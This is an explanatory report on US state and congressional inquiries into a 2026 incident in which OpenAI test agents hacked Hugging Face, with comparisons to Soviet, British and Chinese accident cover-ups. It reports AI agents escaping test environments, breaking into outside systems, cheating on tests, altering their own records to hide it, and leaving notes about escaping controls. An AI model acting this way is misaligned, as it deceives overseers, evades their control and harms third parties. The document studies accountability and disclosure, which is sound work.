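The Senate inquiry did not cause all of this. Meta had dropped the worst passages before Hawley was involved, and SB 243 had been before California's legislature since January. The inquiry probably made the companies move faster, and it kept the subject in the news, but the central facts came from a leaked document and from families.

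California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to 12 leading AI companies about sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. California has since passed another law on children and companion chatbots, SB 1119, which his office mentions in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### Casar's request for the logs

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, people began calling for Congress to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argued that the breach resulted from OpenAI's choices about what to build and how to test it, and that voluntary rules left those choices to the company. Dozens of advocacy groups and academics made a similar request the next day. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI,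 Hugging Face hack* doubted that a Republican Congress would act on the advice of liberal-leaning groups.

At a legislative hearing in California on August 10, a state official said that the breach had not met SB 53's threshold. Lawmakers learned something important about their law from the hearing, but not about the breach. In Washington the same day, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs of their incidents and for answers to a list of questions. *House Dems Seek AI Hearings After OpenAI, Anthropic Hacks* (Bublé, 2026) reports that the group also wanted the heads of the major AI companies to testify.

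Casar belonged to the minority party in the House, so he could not issue a subpoena. Mother Jones reports that he set a deadline of August 24 and that OpenAI replied on August 31. By then, OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' report had been public for five days.

*Mother Jones* also reports that OpenAI eventually provided some of the logs. But Casar told OpenAI on September 2 that its reply was "insufficient" and that it had failed to release the logs as he had asked, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar is the better source on what he received, though OpenAI may have sent him some details from the logs.

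He wrote that the reply revealed serious security errors, including a badly isolated test environment and flaws in outside software. OpenAI had already described both publicly in its technical report.

Casar was also dissatisfied with Anthropic, which he said had left most of his questions at least partly unanswered. In the most useful of these, he asked how often in the past year a model working inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public. An answer would have told outsiders how often this happens in everyday internal use, which they cannot work out from Anthropic's figures for test runs. Casar gave both companies until September 15 to reply again.

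OpenAI had a reasonable argument against publishing the full logs, which contained working attacks and other people's credentials. But that would not justify refusing to share them privately with congressional staff under suitable safeguards, and outside investigators had already read about 1,300 transcripts. Casar correctly objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, although that access had produced far more information than his own letters had.

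### Hawley's sixteen questions

On September 9, Hawley opened a second AI investigation, this time as chair of the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* describes his six-page letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hawley asked for a wide range of documents and answers to 16 questions by October 1.

He said it was "reckless" of OpenAI to let the tests continue after it knew its agents were misbehaving. He relied heavily on the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, but *MeriTalk* points out that the investigators had not established when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. OpenAI's own technical report supports his claim better, because it describes staff letting a run continue on June 27.

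Hawley also complained about OpenAI's redactions and noted that the investigators could not question the research prototype responsible for most of the attack. His letter contained little new evidence, but he had read the reports closely and identified gaps in them.

According to *Mother Jones*, he asked why OpenAI had gone on testing and what it had done to stop its agents from reaching personal information. He also asked for a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment, a public server or another outside system. These questions were well chosen, because OpenAI's August reports had not explained why staff let the run continue, and no outsider had a complete list of incidents.

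A day before the letter, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Hawley cited warnings by Anthropic researchers alongside the breach. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. An OpenAI spokesperson answered both senators by pointing to the company's investigation and detailed report.

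It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's October 1 deadline.

### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", the day before the answers were due. Hawley invited Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company received the invitation the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but OpenAI could have offered another witness. Unlike a hearing, private meetings produce no public transcript.

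The five witnesses who took the oath were Chris Painter, the president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. None of them worked for OpenAI or Hugging Face at the time.

Painter gave the fullest account of the breach, but METR and Redwood had published nearly all his figures in August. One figure differs in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), which puts the number of agents launched in the test at about 10,000, whereas the August report put it in the tens of thousands. The lower figure may be a mistake or may cover only part of the test.

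Painter also explained that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating. The August report included this point, but it is easy to miss in a long technical document, and senators who had read only news reports may have been hearing it for the first time.

Kokotajlo complained mainly about access. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) compares METR to someone invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death but forbidden to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. He wanted Congress to make the industry much more transparent, and his proposals included mandatory disclosure of incident logs to third parties, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

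According to Liu, Gaudette told the senators about an attempted break-in at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that ran the utility's equipment, then quickly tried thousands of passwords. None worked, because the utility had replaced its default passwords. The case shows what AI can add to an ordinary attack, but a person was behind it, so it isn't evidence about agents that escape from their developers.

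The senators disagreed mainly over what to do. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage that their agents cause, as the maker of any faulty product would. Several of his Republican colleagues worried more about falling behind China. At the White House the day before, executives from the largest AI companies, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that a company could stop being morally bound.

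Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the concern that many incidents may never become public. Painter asked the government and companies to publish more about incidents, and several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The hearing was a weak source of facts about OpenAI, but it was a much better way to explain published facts to lawmakers, because people who had examined the evidence could answer follow-up questions.

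### What a subpoena achieved in New York

The New York City Council called five AI companies to a hearing on October 5. According to the council's speaker, Julie Menin, Meta agreed to come, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026). Representatives of all four companies testified under oath.

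SpaceX, whose AI business is called SpaceXAI, did not appear before the New York City Council even after receiving a subpoena. The council then threatened to ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena. SpaceX appeared on October 16, the scheduled date reported in CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*.

The threat of compulsion clearly got people to appear. A city council has much less authority over AI than the U.S. Senate, yet it put an OpenAI representative under oath five days after Altman had declined Hawley's invitation.

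At the first hearing, which lasted nearly ten hours, Menin asked who would be liable if a model caused death or serious financial harm, and the replies frustrated her. None of the four companies could put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. This may have been honest, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. Menin called SpaceXAI's later testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

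Part of the problem was that OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, rather than the staff who noticed agents on the internet in May or who let the suspicious run continue in June. Those staff could have said much more about the breach. A legislature that wants to hear from such people has to identify them and name them in its subpoena.

### Alabama, California and a private lawsuit

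Fifteen attorneys general made the states' first formal demand of OpenAI on August 4. They told the company to preserve every record of the breach, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show it had the tests under control. Iowa led the group, which included Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah.

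On August 24, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further and issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data, his office announced (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). He wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws.

Consumer laws are an awkward legal basis for the investigation because they mostly concern people who buy a product, while the agents had attacked another company during an internal test. Marshall may have a better case if OpenAI misled its customers in Alabama about how safely it worked. The announcement also described a "complete lack of oversight", which is a strong conclusion for the start of an investigation.

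OpenAI responded that it would give its technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings, according to Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The report appeared two days after the subpoena, so OpenAI must have written most of it earlier. But the company knew that several states wanted the records, which gave it a good reason to include the embarrassing parts.

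Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. His inquiry covered cybersecurity incidents and risks in general, not only the Hugging Face breach, so it was more likely than Alabama's to reveal unknown incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

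California later sued. In its complaint, the state counted more than 80 losses of control, about three times as many as OpenAI had reported publicly. That count is the most important new fact known to have come from any of the official inquiries. The state also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the incidents. If so, even with a subpoena the state got the number more easily than the details, and had to go to court to press for more.

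A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had gone to court first, suing OpenAI in California on September 29 for allegedly breaking the state's law against unauthorised computer access. It asked for a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but not for damages. Liu reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

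A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath before trial. LASST may not get that far, because it was not the victim of the breach and may have to persuade the court that it has a right to sue. Hugging Face would have had a more obvious claim, but it had worked closely with OpenAI since July.

The FTC was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers by the end of September. In *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, Singh calls the FTC's investigation the first official U.S. enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. It could reach companies that had disclosed no incidents, which a case about a single breach probably could not.

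### What OpenAI had handed over by December

The table covers what is known of OpenAI's responses by early December 2026. It leaves out the reports that the company published for everyone.

| Who asked | Power behind the request | What OpenAI provided | New facts about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | None | A written reply on August 31, without the logs he wanted | Apparently none |
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena | A promise to share the technical report; further responses are unclear | None known |
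| Hawley | Possible subpoena | No witness; unclear whether it answered the 16 questions | None from the hearing |
| New York City Council | Threat of a subpoena | A letter and one sworn witness | Apparently none |
| California's attorney general | Subpoena | A count of more than 80 losses of control, according to the state | Yes |

The states may have learned more than the public realizes, because documents sent to an attorney general can stay confidential for a long time. Anything OpenAI sent to Hawley's staff could also stay confidential.

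Over the same months, the public learned a great deal from other sources, including the researchers who found the German wiki, who had no legal powers. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. *CBS News* attributes the disclosure to the company's own review of its models' activity. The official inquiries may have encouraged OpenAI to be thorough in that review, but there's no way to tell how much.

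### Whether the inquiries were gestures

*Mother Jones* called Hawley's investigation "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the AI industry rather than a path to meaningful regulation. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its argument rests on Congress's record, since most bills to regulate AI had not reached a committee vote. In Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen was more hopeful but said an investigation was "only a start".

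Defenders of such inquiries can point to three benefits. The first is preserving evidence, where the attorneys general have the best case. AI companies delete many logs on a schedule, and a formal demand makes it legally risky to keep doing so. The August 4 demand may have done little to preserve records of the breach itself, which OpenAI was already sharing with outside investigators. It could have done more to preserve records from May and June that nobody had yet examined. It came too late to save the messages on the agents' first message board on Artifactory, because OpenAI had erased them when it rebuilt the server in July.

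The second is sworn testimony, which has been of little use so far because the witnesses who knew the evidence had already published it and the companies sent policy staff. Sworn interviews with the security staff who handled the June alert would be much more useful, because those staff could explain a decision that OpenAI's report only describes.

The third is that inquiries lead to laws. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy planned an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack other systems. Ohm supported the general idea at the hearing because criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. He wanted strict liability for death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

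But it is hard to show that the inquiries caused these proposals. House members cited the breach when they introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns in the summer, before Casar or Hawley wrote to OpenAI. California enacted its law on independent AI auditors on September 9, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, the same day Hawley sent his letter. The breach and the researchers' warnings probably did more than any hearing to prompt this legislation, though hearings can improve a bill and win it votes.

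Liability could also make disclosure worse. Like a broad reporting duty, it would give developers a reason not to search their old records, and it would discourage them from telling a victim who hasn't noticed the incident.

The critics are therefore right about most of what Congress did in 2026, but not about the states. Casar's letters and the September hearing produced almost no new facts about the breach, while California's investigation apparently produced a figure that OpenAI had not published. The subpoena probably explains only part of the difference. Bonta's office also had lawyers working on the case full time and could threaten to sue, whereas Hawley's subcommittee does not specialise in AI.

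Investigators need technical skill as well as legal power. Arnold and Llerena, the critics of California's reporting law, argue in remarks quoted by Common Dreams that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. METR and Redwood's investigators needed three visits and a lot of computing power to discover that agents had altered their own records, and an attorney general who received the same transcripts might never notice the changes.

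## How states hid earlier accidents: Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and Windscale

A government can try to force a company to disclose information about an accident, but when the government itself is responsible, it can classify the evidence, and no higher authority can subpoena it. The Soviet Union classified evidence after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986. Britain, a democracy, also withheld a report on the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale.

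### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it.

Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. They had a strong motive to lie, because the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. If they had admitted the leak, people would have asked why the army had so much anthrax.

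The city's health workers gave antibiotics to victims' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But posters warned people about uninspected meat, which was not the danger. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until April 11, when at least 21 people had died. An early warning from the army might have saved some of them. Doctors told one family that a relative had died of anthrax, but not how he had caught it, according to CBS News.

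*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how news of the Sverdlovsk accident reached the West. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in October 1979. American analysts then looked again at satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In March 1980 the United States publicly raised the possibility of a leak.

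Some independent experts were unconvinced, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence. He doubted its second-hand sources. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States, and he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". Meselson was honest and well qualified, but the Soviet government had chosen what he could see.

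Inhaled anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, but the timing of the deaths misled people on both sides. New cases appeared for about six weeks, which seemed too long if everyone had breathed in the spores on one day, so the American analysts assumed that some later victims had eaten contaminated meat.

### How Meselson's team found the source

Meselson finally got permission to visit the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, report that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. The team pieced together the cases from other sources:

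- a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families
- interviews with survivors and relatives
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- several hospital lists and five survivors' case histories.

They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew where 66 of the 77 lived and worked, and mapped where each person in that group had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, bringing the total to 60 of 66.

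The team dated the exposure using five patients who lived and usually worked outside the strip. They were reservists who had attended classes at an army base inside it, starting on April 2. The first patient fell ill on April 4. Records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Such winds made up less than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. Farther out on the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

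Contaminated meat could hardly have produced this pattern. But the map could not show how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, while American military intelligence had suggested up to 10 kilograms. The amount mattered for judging whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because a small leak could have come from permitted vaccine research. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme, later said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

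Russian President Boris Yeltsin had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979. He told President Bush the truth in February 1992 and the public in a newspaper interview on May 27, just over 13 years after the leak. He explained his long silence by saying that "nobody has asked me about it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). About a dozen Russian articles had already alleged a cover-up, and some had questioned what Yeltsin knew.

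His admission did not end official denials. In a 1998 interview quoted by Wampler and Blanton, General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Russian defence ministry denied that the army was responsible. He argued that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's compensation list included five people who lived in Compound 19.

### Chernobyl, 1986

Radioactive fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, so the Soviet government could keep the accident itself secret for less than three days. Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4* uses Soviet archives to describe the official response. The table combines that account with the well-documented times of the detection in Sweden and the first announcement.

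| Hours after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reactor 4 explodes at about 1:23 a.m. on April 26 |
| 9 or more | The plant's director signs a report that greatly understates the radiation |
| 19 | Ukraine's government secretly orders preparations to evacuate Pripyat, the plant workers' city |
| 36 | The evacuation begins |
| 56 | Monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detect the fallout |
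| 68 | Soviet media announce the accident |

Officials did not warn people in Pripyat for most of the first day and a half after the accident. National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes a secret letter in which a Soviet observer named Gubarev wrote that the radiation danger in the city was clear within an hour, but "people did not know what to do". The first official report to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, said an evacuation was unnecessary. Officials eventually announced an evacuation but described it as temporary.

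The Soviet government announced the accident to the rest of the country about 12 hours after radiation was detected in Sweden. *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* attributes the announcement to a Swedish threat to make an official request to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The government had already evacuated Pripyat, so it knew by then that the accident was serious.

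Secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. Soviet officials said two people had died at Chernobyl, which was correct for the first day, but American intelligence called the figure "preposterous". In Ukraine, police informers heard people talking about 600 deaths.

On May 21, 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet health ministry ordered Ukrainian doctors not to mention radiation in the records of exposed patients who did not have acute radiation sickness, and to record a nervous complaint instead. This hid the number of people exposed and probably made the records less useful for measuring the harm later.

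### How secrecy about earlier faults contributed to the accident

Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK, which had two dangerous features. One was that the nuclear reaction could speed up if more of the water in the core boiled into steam, because the water absorbed some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The faster reaction then produced more heat and more steam.

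The other feature was the design of the control rods, which operators lowered into the core to slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. If a rod had been fully withdrawn, lowering it first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and replaced it with graphite. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly speed up the reaction before slowing it. On April 26, operators running a test had withdrawn nearly all the rods when they triggered a shutdown.

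IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that this effect was probably decisive, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power. Several people in the Soviet nuclear industry had seen signs of the danger:

- In 1975, an accident at an RBMK reactor in Leningrad revealed major weaknesses in the design.
- In 1982, fuel failed in Chernobyl's own Unit 1.
- In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the problem with the control rods.

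Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. The IAEA blames poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants, so deliberate secrecy may be only part of the reason. But the authorities did hide some accidents on purpose. NDTV's *Soviet documents reveal cover ups at Chernobyl nuclear plant before 1986 disaster* cites a KGB report on a 1982 radiation release at Chernobyl that officials covered up "to prevent panic and provocative rumours".

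Soviet leaders and the KGB had warnings about nuclear plants, but the operators, who most needed those warnings, knew much less. The Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* lists a KGB report from May 1983 that judged the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants dangerous.

Ignalina is the best evidence that secrecy was not the only cause of the Chernobyl accident. The reactor's chief designer told the other plants about the danger from the control rods and promised to change the design, but never did. Most people apparently thought the conditions that made the rods dangerous would never occur. The operators at Chernobyl also made serious mistakes, including changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned state. But they thought the minimum number of rods in the core mattered mainly for keeping the power evenly distributed, and they might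 have kept more in if they had understood that withdrawing them could make a shutdown dangerous.

The accident was therefore predictable to the extent that, before 1986, people knew which type of reactor was dangerous and one way it could fail, though not when or at which plant an accident would happen.

Soviet leaders then concealed the cause. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, reports that on July 3, 1986, the head of the investigating commission told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". The next day, officials circulated a list of secret topics, beginning with the true reasons for the accident. In August, Soviet experts at an IAEA meeting in Vienna put nearly all the blame on the operators. The agency's advisers found this plausible, much as Meselson had accepted the tainted-meat explanation for Sverdlovsk.

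Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect of the control rods in 1987, about 17 months after the accident. A Soviet commission fully described the design faults in 1991, and the IAEA revised its conclusions the following year.

### Windscale, 1957

On October 10, 1957, staff discovered a fire in a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The reactor made plutonium for Britain's nuclear weapons. The fire released radioactive iodine, which can reach people through cows' milk, and within days the authorities banned farms across about 500 square kilometres from selling milk.

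The British public therefore learned of the accident quickly. But when Sir William Penney finished his official inquiry later that month, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish the full report. In November the government released a shorter account, which put much of the blame on errors of judgement by Windscale's staff.

Macmillan was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, which an American law had largely cut off in 1946. He feared that a detailed account of what had gone wrong would make Congress doubt that Britain could be trusted with American technology. This reason for secrecy mattered much less after the two countries signed their agreement in July 1958, but the report stayed secret until January 1988, when the government released it under a rule that opened most official records after 30 years.

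Penney was also an insider. He was a senior member of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, and had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb.

### Comparing the delays

| Accident | When the public learned of it | When the state disclosed the cause | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | Within days | A summary after about a month, the full report after 30 years | A rule on official records |
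| Sverdlovsk | Locally within weeks, with a false cause; foreign press after six months | After 13 years | The Soviet collapse and Yeltsin's admission |
| Chernobyl | After 68 hours | First admission of the rod problem after 17 months, a full account after five years | Fallout in Sweden, then greater openness under Gorbachev |

Open states also conceal accidents, as Britain did after Windscale. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to publish its full findings, but it hid much less. It did not invent a false cause or order doctors to falsify diagnoses, and it told the public its main conclusions within weeks. Britain's secrecy also ended automatically, whereas the full truth about the Soviet accidents came out only as the political system was changing or after it had fallen.

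In all three cases, officials could cite military security as a reason for silence. Compound 19 and the Windscale reactor belonged to weapons programmes, and the ministry behind the RBMK also built nuclear weapons. Some of this secrecy was legitimate because details of weapons production could help an enemy. But classification, like companies' trade secrets, could also protect people from embarrassment.

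Officials can also mislead their own government. The director of the Chernobyl plant understated the radiation to his superiors, so for the first hours Moscow was partly misinformed as well as dishonest. Yeltsin believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about Sverdlovsk, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. Junior officials may withhold bad news because they expect to be punished for it, and leaders who rely on their reports may then give the public false reassurance in good faith. The leaders' concealment becomes deliberate once they know the truth, as the Politburo did by July 1986.

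### What might carry over to AI

None of these accidents involved AI, so any lesson about AI is an inference. Governments would probably have much the same motives for hiding an AI incident. A government whose AI agent broke into a foreign network might want to protect a military programme, avoid admitting that it had broken the law, or keep an ally's trust.

An AI incident would leave different evidence from Chernobyl. Moscow could not stop fallout from drifting to Sweden, and the mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor. An AI incident releases nothing that a foreign monitoring station could measure, but it may leave logs, victims' own records, and traces on public websites, like those OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki.

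Such traces could support the kind of reasoning Meselson's team used. The team had no records from Compound 19, but because the anthrax could only travel with the wind, it could work out the source from who had fallen ill, where they had been and when. Investigators of an AI incident could likewise compare the times and targets of intrusions across several victims. The source would be harder to identify, though, because an agent can work through rented or hijacked computers in another country.

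Digital evidence is also easier to destroy or fake than physical evidence. The KGB needed a special operation to replace a French journalist's soil and water samples from Chernobyl with false ones in 1987, according to Pilbara News' *USSR files show early Chernobyl cover ups*. Someone who controls a server can alter its logs with much less effort, so copies held by outsiders would be especially valuable, like the notes Sverdlovsk's pathologists kept when the KGB took the hospital records.

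Outside experts would also need to choose their own evidence. Meselson and the IAEA's advisers were competent, but they accepted false or incomplete explanations based on what Soviet officials showed them. The investigators at OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem because, at first, the company selected transcripts for them.

An AI agent that got out of control inside a classified network and never reached an outside system would be the hardest case for outsiders to detect. Other governments and the public would probably learn of it only if someone on the staff talked or the state eventually opened its files.

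## China: what officials must be told and what the public may learn

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at a Washington think tank, argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) that AI might produce the next Chernobyl and that the danger is greatest in China. They expected China to have more AI accidents than other countries and to handle them worse. China has since ordered companies to report large computer security incidents to the government within hours, but has not required them to tell the public.

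### Drexel and Kelley's argument

Drexel and Kelley start from China's tolerance of risk. They cite survey results in which nearly four out of five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. China also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they argue that a country trying to overtake a rival usually takes more risks than the leader does. One of their examples is He Jiankui, the scientist who secretly edited human embryos and in 2018 announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

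Drexel and Kelley then argue that disasters in China have few lasting consequences. The Communist Party limits news of them, so the public cannot demand reform and business owners have less reason to be careful. They call the result "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, for example, the government promised reforms and buried the wreckage.

Their remaining premise is that censorship lets small failures grow. Officials risk their jobs by giving superiors bad news, so they hide problems that are still manageable. In the 1990s, local officials spent years suppressing evidence that contaminated blood was spreading HIV. At least a million people caught the virus, and many of the officials later won promotions.

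The point about risk is the weakest of these. Public optimism is poor evidence of how carefully engineers test a model. He Jiankui also went to prison, although Drexel and Kelley attribute the government's change of attitude to outrage abroad. They chose their disasters from more than 60 years of a very large country's history and did not compare the number with any other country's. They make a good case that the Chinese state has repeatedly hidden accidents, but a much weaker one that China has more accidents than other countries.

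Drexel and Kelley conceded that China had not yet had an AI crisis and that the United States, as the leader in the technology, also faced a high risk of damaging failures. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fit this concession. They don't show which country is more dangerous, because a Chinese developer could have had similar incidents without outsiders hearing about them.

SARS and COVID-19 are the best evidence for the premise about censorship. SARS, a respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and went on to infect more than 8,000 people worldwide and kill 774. The government covered it up for about four months. In April 2003 an army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told the press that Beijing had far more cases than officials admitted, and the health minister lost his job. China then spent $850 million on a public health system designed to prevent another cover-up.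 But when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, police reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues. The government did not acknowledge that the disease spread between people until January 20, 2020. By then, seven million people had travelled out of the city. The delay was weeks instead of months, so the reforms may have helped, but the virus still had time to spread across the country and abroad.

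### Accident reports that local officials withhold

Two fires in January 2024 show how much the disclosure of an ordinary accident depends on who investigates it. On January 19, a fire killed 13 boys in a dormitory at Yingcai School in Henan province. Five days later, another killed 39 people in the city of Xinyu. The public heard about both fires quickly but had to wait for the official explanations. A team led by central ministries investigated the Xinyu fire and published its report after eight months (China Daily, 2024). Henan's fire service released the report on the school fire on December 17, 2025, almost 23 months after the deaths.

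Caixin's *Probe Finds Safety Failures in Deadly School Blaze in Central China* (2025) summarises the findings, which embarrassed local officials as well as the school. The school did not have a proper licence. Thirty-four people were sleeping in one room, the smoke detectors had no batteries and the hydrants had no water. Nobody called the fire service until 15 minutes after the fire started. The authorities disciplined 25 officials.

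Two days after the report came out, a court sentenced three people from the school to between six and seven years in prison, according to Xinhua's *Central China court hands down prison sentences to 3 over fatal school* (2025). Officials may therefore have held the report back for the criminal case. Other boarding schools waited almost two years for an official account of what had gone wrong.

On February 27, 2026, Li Haowen, who heads accident investigation at China's Ministry of Emergency Management, acknowledged that while national authorities routinely publish their reports on major accidents in full, local authorities often withhold theirs (Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026)). At the same briefing, he explained a steel-plant explosion that had killed 10 people the previous month. Jiang's *Supervisors blamed for blast at a steel plant that killed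 10* (2026) reports that the plant had kept running while a tank leaked.

The ministry promised to check a random sample of local investigations and to consider whether local governments publish their reports when it assesses their performance. It forbade officials from withdrawing a report a few days after publishing it, and threatened to punish those who mislabel industrial accidents as natural disasters or crimes. GMT8 Press' *Emergency Management Department* (2026) adds that officials may edit a report to protect trade secrets but may not withhold it for that reason. In this respect the Chinese policy is more open than California's SB 53, which keeps individual reports from AI companies confidential. However, the Chinese policy covers workplace accidents, which would not normally include an AI agent breaking into a computer.

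Companies also hide accidents from the Chinese state. In March 2026 a worker died on a construction site in Shenzhen, and the firms involved took him to hospital and arranged compensation without telling the authorities. According to an accident report by the Longgang District government (2026), officials confirmed the death 41 days later, after a tip-off. A report by the Tumxuk city government (2026) describes a worker in Xinjiang who died after falling from scaffolding in July 2021. Local officials learned of the death in March 2026, when the ministry passed down a tip. In both cases the government investigated and published the result, so a tip to the Chinese state can sometimes make a concealed accident public.

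Talking to the public is riskier. China Digital Times, a site that archives censored material, describes a deleted WeChat article in which a former health reporter analysed an official report on lead poisoning among kindergarten children and listed the institutions that had failed. The government had already released the report, so the deletion cannot have kept its contents secret. But the deletion made it harder to discuss who was to blame, which is close to what Drexel and Kelley mean by disaster amnesia.

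### Reporting a cybersecurity incident

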